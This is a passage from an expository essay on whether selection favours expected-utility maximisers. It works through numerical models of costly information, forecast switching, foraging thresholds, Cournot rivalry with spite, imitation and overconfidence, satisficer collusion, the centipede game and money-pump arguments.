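where V_I is the variance of the return for someone who has the information and V_U is the variance for someone who sees only the price. Suppose that a is 1, that the part traders can learn has a variance of 3, and that the other part has a variance of 1. If nobody is informed, V_U is 4 and the information is worth 0.69. With a suitable amount of variation in supply, V_U is 2 when half of traders are informed and 1.33 when all are, so the value falls to 0.35 and then to 0.14.

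If the fee is 0.35, half of traders therefore pay it. Halving the fee raises the share to 88 per cent. Nobody pays a fee above 0.69, and everyone pays one below 0.14. More precise information may reduce the share who pay, because when informed traders are almost certain of the return, they trade so heavily that a few of them are enough to reveal it to everyone else.

The paper's title refers to the case without random supply. If even a few traders paid for information, the price would reveal everything they knew, so each of them would do better to stop paying. But if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, and paying would be worthwhile again as long as the fee was not too high. No share of informed traders is therefore an equilibrium in this case, and the price cannot perfectly reflect information that is costly to obtain.

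The uninformed traders in this model maximise expected utility and know exactly how prices relate to returns, so they are not satisficers. The model shows why an advantage in information shrinks as more people acquire that information, but someone who ignored both prices and the news would do worse than the model's uninformed traders. The equilibrium also doesn't establish whether informed or uninformed traders would gain wealth faster. Their expected utilities are equal, but informed traders may take much larger positions, so their wealth could still grow at a different rate.

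### Switching between forecasts

Farmers who sell a perishable crop must decide how much to plant before they know the price. *A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) models such farmers as choosing each period between buying a perfect price forecast and using a free one that assumes the last price will recur. They tend to switch to the forecast that has recently earned more.

Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, shows that with linear supply and demand, the perfect forecast earns more by

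(s/2)(p_t − p_{t−1})²,

before its cost, where s measures how strongly planned output responds to the expected price. The value of a perfect forecast therefore depends on how much prices change, which in turn depends on how many producers use it.

Suppose customers buy 30 − p units at a price of p dollars, farmers produce two units for each dollar of the price they expect, and a perfect forecast costs $30. Supply equals demand at a price of $10. Each year, 90 per cent of farmers use whichever forecast earned more the year before, and the rest use the other. If most farmers start with the free forecast and the price is $11, they plant too much, and the price falls to $8.50. Then they plant too little, and it rises to $12.25. The following year it falls to $6.63.

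The last change made the free forecast wrong by $5.63, which reduced the profits of farmers who used it by $31.60. Most farmers now buy the perfect forecast, and the price returns to $10.24. With the price so close to equilibrium, the free forecast is almost as accurate as the perfect one, so most farmers stop buying the perfect one. The price swings then grow again, and seven years later the price is down to $5.88.

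Both types persist, but their shares keep changing because each does better when it is rare. If few farmers pay for the perfect forecast, price swings grow until paying is worthwhile. Once most farmers pay, the price hardly moves and the free forecast is good enough. Brock and Hommes found that in an unstable market where perfect forecasts are costly, prices can become chaotic when farmers switch forecasts more readily in response to past profits. Such farmers are in one sense more rational, but their switching makes the market less predictable.

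In a stable market, where supply responds less strongly to price than demand does, the swings die out on their own. Most producers then use the free forecast permanently. A few still buy the perfect forecast, but only because Brock and Hommes assume that the less profitable forecast never loses all its users. Selection acting on inherited rules would eventually remove the few who buy the perfect forecast.

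### Animals that ignore the better patch

The standard prediction in ecology is that animals divide themselves between feeding patches in proportion to the food in each, so that none can gain by moving. A patch with five times as much food as another should attract five times as many animals. In practice, fewer animals than predicted usually feed at the richer patch. One explanation, proposed by Mann (2021) in *Evolution of heterogeneous perceptual limits and indifference in competitive foraging*, is that some animals evolve to ignore the difference in food.

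Each animal in the model has a threshold τ and moves only if the other patch would give it at least τ more food. Smaller thresholds require sharper senses, so the model subtracts α/(1 + τ) from each animal's payoff. An animal with an infinite threshold loses nothing and is equally likely to end up in either patch. It is a satisficer with an aspiration level so low that it accepts any patch.

Suppose the richer patch has five times as much food, α is 0.5, and we measure food so that the average per animal is 1. In equilibrium, 59 per cent of animals are indifferent, and the other 41 per cent are discerning and all feed at the richer patch. That patch has 83 per cent of the food but only 70 per cent of the animals, so each animal there gets 1.18 units, compared with 0.56 at the poorer patch. The discerning animals use 0.31 units on their senses, which leaves them 0.87. The indifferent ones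 also get 0.87 on average, because they feed at each patch half the time. They do as well without looking because the discerning animals crowd the richer patch, which reduces the difference in food per animal between the patches.

No animal in this equilibrium is a full maximiser. The discerning animals have a threshold of 0.62, exactly the difference between the two patches. An animal with a threshold of zero would choose the same patch, but its senses would use 0.50 units of food, leaving it only 0.68. Since the total amount of food is fixed, sharper senses also leave the population worse off. If every animal were indifferent, each would get 1 unit on average and use none of it on sharper senses. But a single discerning animal would get much more than the others, so selection does not preserve this arrangement.

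In Mann's simulations, nearly all animals were discerning when the cost of perception was low, and all were indifferent when it was high. Both kinds survived at intermediate costs. The mathematical solution has more indifferent animals at low costs than the simulations did. In the example, a third of animals remain indifferent even as the cost approaches zero, because the half of them that go to the poorer patch are enough to fill it. Mann attributes their absence from the low-cost simulations to mutation, which keeps producing animals with slightly different thresholds.

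The starting point also matters, although each kind does better when rare. When all the simulated animals began with perfect perception, they gradually lost some of it and then split into two groups after about 100 generations. When they all began indifferent, they stayed that way for 3,000 generations. Sharper senses carry a fitness penalty, and a slight improvement does not let an animal detect the difference between patches, so perception has to improve a lot before it helps. With a mutation rate three times as high, some animals' perception improved enough, and the mixed population appeared.

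Changing environments can support more types. If the ratio of food between patches alternates between two to one and ten to one, the population may divide into animals that notice both differences, those that notice only the larger one, and those that notice neither. Mann compares the last group to investors who buy the whole market without judging individual shares. He acknowledges that other factors could also explain why animals underuse rich patches. For example, travel between patches may take too much time or energy, or some animals may compete better than others.

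### Satisficers who already choose correctly

In all these models, maximisers gain something by deciding differently from their rivals. Satisficers can also persist because they already do what a maximiser would do. Suppose everyone in a country drives on the right. A newcomer who works out which side is best will drive on the right, and so will someone who has always done so without thinking about it. The second driver is just as safe and has saved the effort of working it out.

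Stahl (1993), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, applied this reasoning to the evolution of intelligence in games. Some players always use the same strategy, while smarter ones work out what others will do and respond. Selection removes players with bad fixed strategies but need not remove those whose strategy happens to be right. Abhijit Banerjee and Jörgen Weibull likewise found in 1995 that players with fixed strategies can survive alongside optimisers, even in games where being known for a fixed strategy gives no advantage.

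This route leads to coexistence only if thinking reduces fitness little or not at all. If thinking does reduce fitness and the right action never changes, the thinkers disappear, because they lose fitness working out an answer that others have inherited. If thinking doesn't affect fitness, the two types do equally well, and their shares drift at random. In either case, the habitual players behave as if they were maximisers.

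Players can also think to different depths. In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level chooses the best response to the level below. Mohlin (working paper 2009, revised and published 2012) studied which levels evolution would favour and found that, under plausible conditions, lower levels coexist with higher ones.

A choice between two roads shows how this can happen. Suppose the journey takes 10 + 40b minutes by bridge and 20 + 40(1 − b) minutes by tunnel, where b is the share of drivers who use the bridge. A level-1 driver expects others to choose at random, which would make the bridge quicker, and so takes the bridge. A level-2 driver expects everyone else to take the bridge, and so takes the tunnel. If all drivers were at level 2, the tunnel would take an hour and the bridge only ten minutes, so a level-1 driver would do far better. When 62.5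 per cent of drivers are at level 1, every journey takes 35 minutes and the two levels do equally well.

A level-3 driver expects others to use the tunnel and so takes the bridge, as a level-1 driver does with less reasoning. If each extra level of reasoning is equivalent to a one-minute delay, level-3 drivers are always two minutes worse off than level-1 drivers and disappear. Level-2 drivers survive because they take the tunnel instead, and their share falls only from 37.5 to 36 per cent.

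Fixed habits are less successful when the right action changes. Suppose that thinking reduces a type's growth factor by 1 per cent every season, and that a change in conditions halves the growth factor of habitual players for one season, after which they acquire the new habit. A halving every 69 seasons reduces long-run growth about as much as a 1 per cent reduction every season. The thinkers therefore take over if changes are more frequent than that, and the habitual players do if changes are rarer.

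*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) makes a similar argument about the ability to learn what other people want. Players with this ability can use what they learned about their opponents in one game to predict how those opponents will behave in another. If new games keep appearing, these players have a clear advantage over less sophisticated ones, even if the ability has a small drawback.

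Which behaviour selection favours also depends on how many different games agents play. In the model of *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, complexity costs favour a simple fixed action when agents play only one game. When they play many, keeping a separate habit for each also becomes complex, and a general rule that works reasonably well in all of them may be simpler.

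## Why maximisers can do worse when rivals react

When a market has only a few firms, each firm's output affects its rivals' profits and may change what they do. A firm that does not maximise profit can then earn more than one that does, even if working out the best output takes no time or effort.

Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product, and its price in dollars is 120 minus their total output. If its rival makes q units, a firm earns the most by making (120 − q)/2. If both firms follow this rule, each makes 40 units and earns $1,600, and neither can gain by changing its output alone. Economists call this the Cournot equilibrium, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed such markets in 1838.

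| Outputs | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | $40 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 50 and 40 | $30 | $1,500 | $1,200 |
| 50 and 35 | $35 | $1,750 | $1,225 |
| 60 and 60 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 30 and 30 | $60 | $1,800 | $1,800 |

### Losing less than the rival

If the first firm raises its output to 50 and the second stays at 40, the first firm's profit falls by $100 and the second's by $400. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls such behaviour spiteful and uses it to argue against Friedman's claim. The spiteful firm is less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but more likely to survive than its rival.

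The first firm's profit lead over the second is (q₁ − q₂)(120 − q₁ − q₂), which is largest at q₁ = 60 whatever the second firm does. A firm that cares only about beating its rival will therefore make 60 units. If both firms do so, the price falls to zero, which equals their cost, as in a textbook market with many competitors.

Spite helps only when a firm's survival depends on how it compares with the rivals it harms. Suppose a thousand towns each have two such firms, and capital flows to whichever firms earn most anywhere in the country. A firm that makes 50 units while its rival makes 40 earns $1,500, but almost every other firm earns $1,600, so the spiteful firm attracts less capital than they do.

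Spiteful firms can still win in a market with many firms, but they then behave almost exactly like profit maximisers. With 11 firms, profit maximisers produce 10 units each, and firms that ignore their own effect on the price produce 10.9. With 119 firms, they produce 1 and 1.008 units respectively.

### Copying the most successful firm

Firms can reach the same outcome without any spite. In *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (1996, published in 1997), Vega Redondo models firms that copy successful rivals and occasionally try a different output. In the long run, every firm produces the quantity that would maximise its profit if it could not affect the price.

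Suppose both firms in the two-firm market make 40 units and one tries 50. It earns $1,500 against its rival's $1,200, so the rival copies it, and both then earn $1,000. If one then tries 55, it earns $825 against $750, and the other copies it. Output keeps rising until both firms make 60. If one then cuts back to 50, it earns $500 and its rival $600, so the rival doesn't copy it. Winter's satisficing firms reached the competitive outcome only if each was small relative to the market, but imitators can reach it even when there are just two.

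Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, show that even the slightest difference in costs undermines this result. Suppose both firms make 50 units, the first at no cost and the second at $1 a unit. If the first cuts its output to 49, it earns $1,029 and the second earns $1,000, so the second copies the cut. Output can now fall as well as rise, and in the long run the firms spend some time at every output level, with both making the same amount. In the researchers' laboratory experiment, however, the competitive outcome still predicted subjects' behaviour well.

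The outcome also depends on whether firms remember past profits. Firms that remember earning $1,600 each at 40 units may not stay at 50, where each earns $1,000. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, finds that imitators with some memory can settle anywhere between the Cournot output and the competitive one.

*Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly* (Schipper 2005, published 2009) models a market with both imitators and optimisers. Imitators copy last period's most profitable firm, while optimisers choose the most profitable response to what their rivals produced last period. Optimising costs nothing, unlike in Conlisk's model.

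If an imitator produces 50 units and an optimiser 35, neither changes its output, because the imitator already earns more and the optimiser has already chosen its best response. If instead the imitator produces 30 and the optimiser 45, the optimiser earns more, so the imitator copies it and also produces 45. The optimiser then cuts back to 37.5, and the imitator earns $1,688 to the optimiser's $1,406. The imitator won't copy that cut, because at any positive price the firm that produces less also earns less.

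Schipper proves that such markets settle only where imitators earn at least as much as optimisers. If firms also make occasional mistakes, and each extra unit costs more to make than the last, imitators earn strictly more in the long run. They may still earn little, however. For example, an imitator already making 100 units earns $1,000 while the optimiser makes 10 units and earns $100, but both would earn more at the Cournot equilibrium.

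An optimiser could copy the imitator, but that would reduce its own profit. If the imitator makes 60 units, the optimiser earns $900 by making 30 units and nothing by making 60.

His optimisers are short-sighted, but he argues that better forecasts would not help them much, because the best reply to a large output is still a small one. They have an advantage when demand changes. Suppose the market grows so that the price becomes 180 minus total output. The optimiser immediately moves from 35 to 65 units and earns $4,225, while the imitator, still at 50, earns $3,250. The imitator then copies the new output, and within five periods its total profit since the change has caught up with the optimiser's. Demand would have to grow this much every few periods for the optimiser to stay ahead.

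Schipper concludes that selection would remove the optimisers. This holds when all firms share one market, but not necessarily when firms from a large population meet in pairs. Suppose, for simplicity, that imitators always make 60 units. Two imitators who meet earn nothing, whereas an optimiser who meets an imitator earns $900. Imitators earn more than optimisers only when they are rare, so the two types coexist, with imitators making up about 18 per cent of the population.

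In *Unbeatable imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012) ask how far a clever opponent can get ahead of an imitator. The idea came from an experiment in which people played a Cournot game against computer programs and, on average, easily beat every program except the one that imitated.

Suppose the opponent knows exactly what the imitator will do, and both start at 40 units. The opponent can gain a lead of $300 by making 50 units, another $75 by moving to 55 once the imitator has copied her, and another $25 by moving to 60 after it copies her again. She could also gain the whole $400 at once by going straight to 60. No other sequence gains her more, because her lead in each period equals the difference between 120q − q² for her output and for the imitator's. That formula gives $3,200 at 40 units and reaches its maximum of $3,600 at 60. Each time the imitator copies her, its value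 rises to match hers, so her leads can't add up to more than $400.

Duersch and colleagues prove that an opponent can exploit an imitator without limit only in games that contain a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. There, someone who copies the last winning move always loses to an opponent who plays the move that beats it. The result covers games between two players in identical positions, and it compares the imitator's payoff only with the opponent's. An imitator can therefore do as well as its opponent and still make no money, as happens when two firms each produce 60 units.

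### When a mistaken belief pays

In the table's third row, the second firm responds to the first firm's output of 50 units by cutting its own to 35. The first firm then earns $1,750, more than in the Cournot equilibrium, so it gains even if selection depends on how its profit compares with that of firms in other towns.

A profit maximiser cannot easily get this result by announcing that it will make 50 units. If the rival did make 35, the maximiser's best output would be 42.5, and a rival that knows this will not believe the announcement. A firm that overestimates what customers will pay by $15 really does want to make 50 units when its rival makes 35, so its mistake commits it to a large output. A rival that understands the mistake can do no better than make 35.

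Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, generalise this example. They separate the direct effect of a bias, which comes from the agent's own behaviour, from the indirect effect, which comes from other people's responses. If a firm makes 41 units instead of 40 and its rival does not respond, it earns $1,599, so the direct effect is a $1 loss. If the rival responds by making 39.5 units, the firm earns $1,619.50. Because profit hardly changes close to its maximum, a small enough bias has a negligible direct effect, but its indirect effect is usually not negligible.

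"What to Maximize if You Must" (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that in almost every game with continuous choices, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of the bias benefits the player who has it because of how rivals respond. That amount may be negative, such as spite instead of altruism. So if types with higher pay-offs spread and players can observe each other's preferences, the population does not end up consisting only of pay-off maximisers. The theorem does not establish how large the surviving biases will be, or that unbiased agents vanish. It also does not cover games with only a few possible actions, where a small bias may not change anyone's behaviour.

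In one of their examples, firms differ in how much they overestimate demand, and selection leads to a single level of overconfidence. If we extend their formula to two firms with identical products, each ends up overestimating the price by $24, makes 48 units and earns $1,152. An unbiased firm would earn $1,024 against such a rival. Selection for higher profit therefore leaves both firms with less than the $1,600 each would earn if both were unbiased.

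Each biased firm still has consistent preferences and chooses the best action according to its mistaken view of the market. The theorem therefore counts against the claim that selection produces agents who maximise their actual pay-offs, but not against the claim that it produces expected-utility maximisers. Salahshour (2025), in *Perceptual Rationality*, takes a similar approach to groups whose members can contribute to a shared good. In this model, everyone acts rationally on their own perception of the costs and benefits. Those perceptions evolve, and different types can coexist or replace each other in cycles.

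### What rivals can observe

A bias cannot influence rivals who don't know about it. If the second firm assumes it faces an ordinary maximiser, it makes 40 units, and the overconfident firm's 50 units earn it only $1,500. Heifetz and colleagues cite several models in which pay-off maximisation is stable if nobody can observe anyone else's preferences.

A bias may still raise profits if rivals only sometimes recognise it. Suppose a rival recognises the firm's bias with probability p, and makes 40 units when it does not. A firm that makes 50 units then earns $1,500 + $250p on average, which exceeds $1,600 if p is above 40 per cent. For a firm that makes 41 units, p only has to exceed about 5 per cent. A small bias is therefore profitable at a much lower probability of recognition than a large one. Heifetz and colleagues likewise show that biases persist in their example when firms observe each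 other's preferences with some error.

Other firms may also fake a bias. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes mutants that mimic the behaviour of an inefficient population but cooperate when they meet each other. In a population of overconfident firms, such mutants would make 48 units and earn $1,152 against the others, and make 30 units and earn $1,800 among themselves. Whether they spread depends on how much it costs them to follow a more complicated rule and recognise each other.

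In large markets, a commitment works only if the firm making it can become large. If no firm can supply more than a thousandth of the market, one firm's output hardly affects the price, so its rivals have no reason to respond.

### Satisficers who keep up with the average

The imitators and overconfident firms are not satisficers, because they have no aspiration level. But satisficers can also gain from how others respond. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2026) describes a game in which two brothers each name a number from one to ten. If the numbers differ, the brother with the lower number receives that number plus twelve, and the other receives his own number. If they name the same number, each receives double that number.

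If both brothers name ten, each gets 20, but either could get 21 by naming nine. Maximisers therefore keep undercutting each other until both numbers are low, and then one of them does better by returning to ten. Two satisficers who accept their second-best response can stay at ten. A satisficer whose brother is a maximiser does worse, because he gets only 10 in the round when his brother names nine.

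Huw Dixon showed in 2000 how selection could favour pairs of satisficers in an economy of many separate two-firm markets. In his model, a firm must earn at least the average profit in the long run to survive, so its aspiration level cannot stay below that average. A firm that earns less than its aspiration level experiments with other outputs. Dixon proved that, under fairly weak conditions, the economy almost always ends up with the two firms in every market colluding.

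In the market from the table, two firms can earn at most $3,600 between them, by making 30 units each. If a pair happens to do this, each firm earns $1,800, which is never below average, so both keep making 30 units. Two firms at the Cournot equilibrium earn $1,600 each and are satisfied with that if the average is $1,500. But as more pairs reach $1,800 each, the average passes $1,600 and these firms start to experiment too. The experimenting stops only when every pair colludes.

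These satisficers earn more than pairs of maximisers, and their customers pay $60 a unit instead of $40. Selection favours collusion here because it acts on differences in profit between firms in separate markets. When it acts on the difference between two firms in the same market, it favours spite.

Rajeeva Karandikar, Dilip Mookherjee, Debraj Ray and Fernando Vega-Redondo found in 1998 that two satisficers can learn to cooperate without comparing themselves with anyone else. Each player repeats an action if its pay-off meets his aspiration level, and may switch if it falls short. The aspiration level moves gradually towards the pay-offs he has received, with occasional random shocks. If it moves slowly enough and shocks are rare, both players end up cooperating most of the time.

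Suppose two firms can each make either 30 or 42 units. They earn $1,800 each if both make 30 and $1,512 each if both make 42. If one makes 30 and the other 42, the larger producer earns $2,016 and the smaller $1,440. If both firms aspire to earn $1,750, they are both satisfied only when each makes 30 units, so they keep switching until they reach that outcome. If their aspirations had fallen quickly to $1,512 while both made 42, they would have stayed at 42.

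### When exploiters can invade

A firm that always chooses the larger output may take advantage of such satisficers. Suppose a satisficer aspires to earn $1,750 and switches output whenever it earns less. Against an exploiter that always makes 42 units, its profit alternates between $1,440 and $1,512, so it keeps switching. The exploiter's profit alternates between $2,016 and $1,512, averaging $1,764. Two satisficers that each make 30 units earn $1,800 each, so a rare exploiter grows more slowly than they do and cannot invade.

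A less greedy exploiter does better. If the larger output is 36 instead of 42, the exploiter alternates between earning $1,944 and $1,728, averages $1,836, and can invade. In this example, exploitation succeeds if the average of what the exploiter earns from a cooperating partner and from a retaliating one is higher than the reward for mutual cooperation, which is the case whenever the larger output is below 40.

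Adjustable aspirations give satisficers some protection. Suppose a satisficer starts with an aspiration of $1,800, which moves 1 per cent of the way towards its latest profit each round. After about 85 rounds against the milder exploiter, the aspiration has fallen to $1,728. The satisficer then keeps making 36 units, and the exploiter earns only $1,728 a round from then on. By about round 125, the exploiter has lost its earlier lead over members of a cooperating pair. It can therefore invade if partners separate sooner than that, but not if they stay together much longer. Slower adjustment makes it easier for two satisficers to reach cooperation, but also gives an exploiter more time.

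In 1999, Martin Posch, Alexander Pichler and Karl Sigmund studied when selection or learning could adjust aspirations so that satisficers reach an efficient outcome. They found that it could in some games with two players and two actions, but their results suggested that rules that respond only to a player's own pay-off are not enough in many others.

### Optimists who pass up a small gain

Being predictably rational can also be a handicap when players move in turn. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studies the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with every pass. In the main version, a player who ends the game takes four fifths of the pot, and if both pass to the end, the first player gets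 25.6 and the second 6.4.

At the last of the six turns, the second player gets 12.8 by taking and 6.4 by passing, so it is better to take. A first player who foresees this does better to take 6.4 on the fifth turn than to pass and get 3.2. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so a rational first player who expects the second to reason the same way takes 0.4 immediately, leaving the second with 0.1.

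One type in the model always stops at the first opportunity, as this reasoning recommends. Non-reasoners aim for the highest possible pay-off and ignore what the other player might do. The remaining types work out a response to someone who reasons one step less than they do, with a chance of error at each step. Some err in either direction, optimists only towards stopping later, and pessimists only towards stopping earlier. Players tend to copy others who earn more.

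Against a non-reasoner, the type that always stops at once earns 0.4 when it moves first and 0.8 when it moves second, while a player who reasons one step ahead without error earns 6.4 and 12.8. Saponara and colleagues found that all the types they compared stayed about equally common under very weak selection, but the type that always stops at once almost disappeared under stronger selection.

They chose error rates to match how people had played in two earlier experiments. At the higher rate, 19 per cent, optimists who reason one step ahead took over completely when selection was strong. With the weaker selection that best fitted the experiment, the model also had a stable mixture of 60 per cent optimists and 40 per cent non-reasoners. At the lower rate, 6 per cent, optimists made up more than 60 per cent of the population under strong selection, and the most common depth of reasoning became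 two steps.

Deep reasoning failed even though the model imposes no explicit penalty on it. Each extra step adds a chance of error, so longer chains of reasoning are less reliable. Optimism had little effect in games of four turns but a larger effect in games of eight, where the final pot is much bigger. When errors became too common, non-reasoners took over.

The losing "rational" type is a fixed rule for playing against people who reason perfectly. A maximiser who knew how the population behaved would wait longer before stopping, because most others pass. The model therefore shows that selection can remove players who wrongly assume everyone else is rational, but it does not test a maximiser with correct beliefs. It also covers only one kind of game and gives every player the same starting assumptions about others.

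## Whether inconsistent choosers lose their resources to others

Firms that compete for customers take resources from each other indirectly. An agent with inconsistent preferences may face a more direct threat. A trader who knows those preferences can offer it a series of deals that it likes one by one but that together leave it poorer. Such a series is a money pump, which economists also call a Dutch book. Many writers have inferred that selection favours agents who satisfy the axioms of expected utility. The argument has these premises:

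- An agent that violates the axioms will accept some series of trades that leaves it certainly worse off.
- Someone will offer it those trades.
- The losses will slow its growth or bankrupt it.

Stuart Armstrong stated the first premise in *Money pumping* (2009): "using alternate decision theories is bad for your wealth". Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, distinguishes the whole argument from a similar one that does not involve selection, in which economists notice that people seldom trade themselves into poverty and infer that few people have preferences that would make them do so.

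### A pump with prices

*Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) traces the money-pump argument to Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who published it in 1955. Johan Gustafsson retells their example in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A university offers someone a full professorship at $5,000 a year. She prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each step in rank is worth more to her than $500. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the extra $1,000 matters more to her than the difference in rank. The dean charges $20 for every change of contract. She pays to move from the full professorship to the assistant post, then to the associate post, then back to the full professorship. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat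 the cycle.

How much money pumps matter for selection depends on how often they happen. If she has $10,000 and goes through the cycle of trades once a day, she will be broke in under six months. If she instead loses 0.6 per cent of her wealth once a year, her type's share of all wealth will take a century to fall from half to 35 per cent. Gustafsson's argument is about rationality, so it does not require pumps to be common. He holds that preferences are irrational if, in even one possible situation, they would force someone to pay for what she could have kept for free, and he says explicitly that he does not claim such situations are likely.

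Sometimes an inconsistent agent loses resources without anyone exploiting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. The bird described earlier also had food preferences that formed a cycle, but it lost nothing, because no one in the wild offers to swap a bird's food for a fee.

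Consistent agents can lose their resources too. A bettor who likes risk enough to stake half his wealth on the 60 per cent coin each round would lose almost all of it long before someone who paid the dean once a year did.

### What a satisficer can lose

Suppose a satisficer with an aspiration level of 100 holds 130 and accepts any trade that leaves it with at least 100. A trader offers it 120 for what it has, then 110, then 100. It accepts each offer but would refuse anything less, so it can lose at most 30. The professor, by contrast, can go on paying until her money runs out.

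Like the house seller with a fixed threshold, this satisficer can meet every axiom. It is indifferent between 130 and 100. Armstrong's definition of a money pump requires the agent to find at least one of the trades advantageous, and this satisficer finds none advantageous.

Selection works against a satisficer that stops at 100 seeds only if having more than 100 would increase its fitness. A small bird that needs 100 seeds to survive the night is as safe with 100 as with 130, provided nothing else goes wrong. If it might drop 20 seeds on the way to its roost, the extra 30 could save its life. If fitness is proportional to the number of seeds held, a satisficer with 100 seeds is 23 per cent less fit than a bird with 130.

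The limit of 30 applies only to what the satisficer holds now. If its wealth would grow by 5 per cent a year and its aspiration stays at 100, the trader can take the growth every year. After 50 years the satisficer still has 100, while a rival that started with 100 and kept its growth has about 1,150. A satisficer whose aspiration rises to match its holdings avoids this loss. Other ways of adjusting make the losses worse. For example, an agent that accepts any trade leaving it at least 95 per cent of its current holdings has no lower limit, and ten trades can take it from 130 to 78.

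### Refusing the trades

The dean's scheme fails if the professor looks ahead and knows that he will make exactly three offers. She can work out that she would pay to get the full professorship back if she held the associate contract. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead her back to the full professorship, $60 poorer. She would rather keep the assistant post, so she stops after the first swap, having paid $20 for a post she wanted.

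Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, accepts that foresight defeats the standard money pump, but describes sequences of offers in which foresight leads a chooser with cyclic preferences to a loss. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, address the same problem. In the version in Gustafsson's book, the exploiter asks for the money first.

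Suppose the dean tells the professor that she can pay him $20 to keep her full professorship and hear no more offers. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post, both for free. She knows that she would accept the assistant post if it came to the last offer, because she prefers it to the full professorship. She would therefore take the associate post, because she prefers that to the assistant post. So her choice now is between the associate post and the full professorship less $20. She prefers the latter, so she pays, although she could have kept her contract for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that a longer sequence of this kind can extract more than $1 million.

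His argument assumes that only the options still open should affect a choice. Someone who also considers what she has given up can avoid the loss. Suppose the professor never accepts anything worse than a contract she holds or has already given up. She refuses to pay the $20, and she refuses the associate post because she likes it less than the full professorship. She then accepts the assistant post, having paid nothing. The same rule stops the original scheme after one swap, even if she doesn't know what the dean will offer next.

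But this rule makes her act against one of her preferences. When she refuses the associate post, she expects to end up with the assistant post, which she likes less. Gustafsson also argues that sticking to a plan runs into problems once its defenders spell it out. These objections matter less for selection, which depends on what she ends up with and not on whether she can justify how she got it.

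In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) show that behaviour can be invulnerable to money pumps, as they define it, and meet a further requirement they call maximal opportunism, while satisfying none of the usual consistency assumptions. To recover those assumptions, they need two more conditions, which together with maximal opportunism imply that the agent chooses according to a ranking and obeys Savage's sure-thing principle, under which outcomes that two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. Selection against agents who fall for money pumps would therefore not be enough to produce expected-utility maximisers, unless something also selected for the extra conditions.

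### When exploiters compete

Laibson gives an example of how a market can protect people from their own mistakes. Someone who thinks that eating an apple will save his life would pay $10 million for one, but he pays the ordinary price because sellers charge everyone the same. He risks overpaying only if he thinks that the apple must come from one particular farm and the farm's owner knows he thinks so.

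In Laibson's next example, a consumer's preferences change over time. On each of three days, she cares half as much about each later day as about the present one. Her utility is ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃) on the first day and ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃ on the second, where cₜ is her consumption on day t. On the first day she gives the second and third days equal weight, and she does not foresee that she will favour the second when it comes. She starts with 3 units of consumption for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third.

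| Consumption on days 1, 2 and 3 | One trader makes all the offers | Traders compete |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first day's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second day's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On the first day, the chooser wants to even out her consumption over the last two days, and on the second she wants to undo the change. A single trader can offer her both exchanges on terms she is only just willing to accept. She ends up with less on every day, and he keeps about 6 per cent of her total consumption. When traders compete, they offer better terms until she can exchange consumption between days one for one. She still changes her mind, but she finishes with what she had at the start. Even the single trader could have taken nothing from her if she had foreseen her change of mind.

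*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves that in competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) explains that the theorem applies when current and future prices are known and fixed. The theorem also requires time-separable preferences, meaning that utility is a sum of separate terms for each day's consumption.

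Selden and Wei describe Laibson and Yariv's own example of a consumer whose preferences are not separable and who would willingly give away wealth. On the first day, she cares only about c₃, her consumption on the third day. On the second day, her utility is ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂, where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is ½, prices are equal, and she consumes nothing on the first day. If she reaches the second day with 0.8 units of wealth, she will leave only 0.2 for the third. If she reaches it with 0.5, she will leave all of it. On the first day, she would therefore willingly give away 0.3 units. Selden and Wei prove that some preferences without separability are also safe, including some for which a single unchanging utility function fits everything the consumer does.

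Competition removes the exploiter's profit but not the cost of trading. If each trade used up 0.02 units, the consumer in the table would still lose 0.04 by trading back and forth. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people are mistaken about their own future behaviour.

The theorem does not cover the professor, whose preferences form a cycle at a single moment. Competition would still help her, because if several deans could rewrite her contract, none could charge much more than the cost of the paperwork. But she might keep paying that fee indefinitely.

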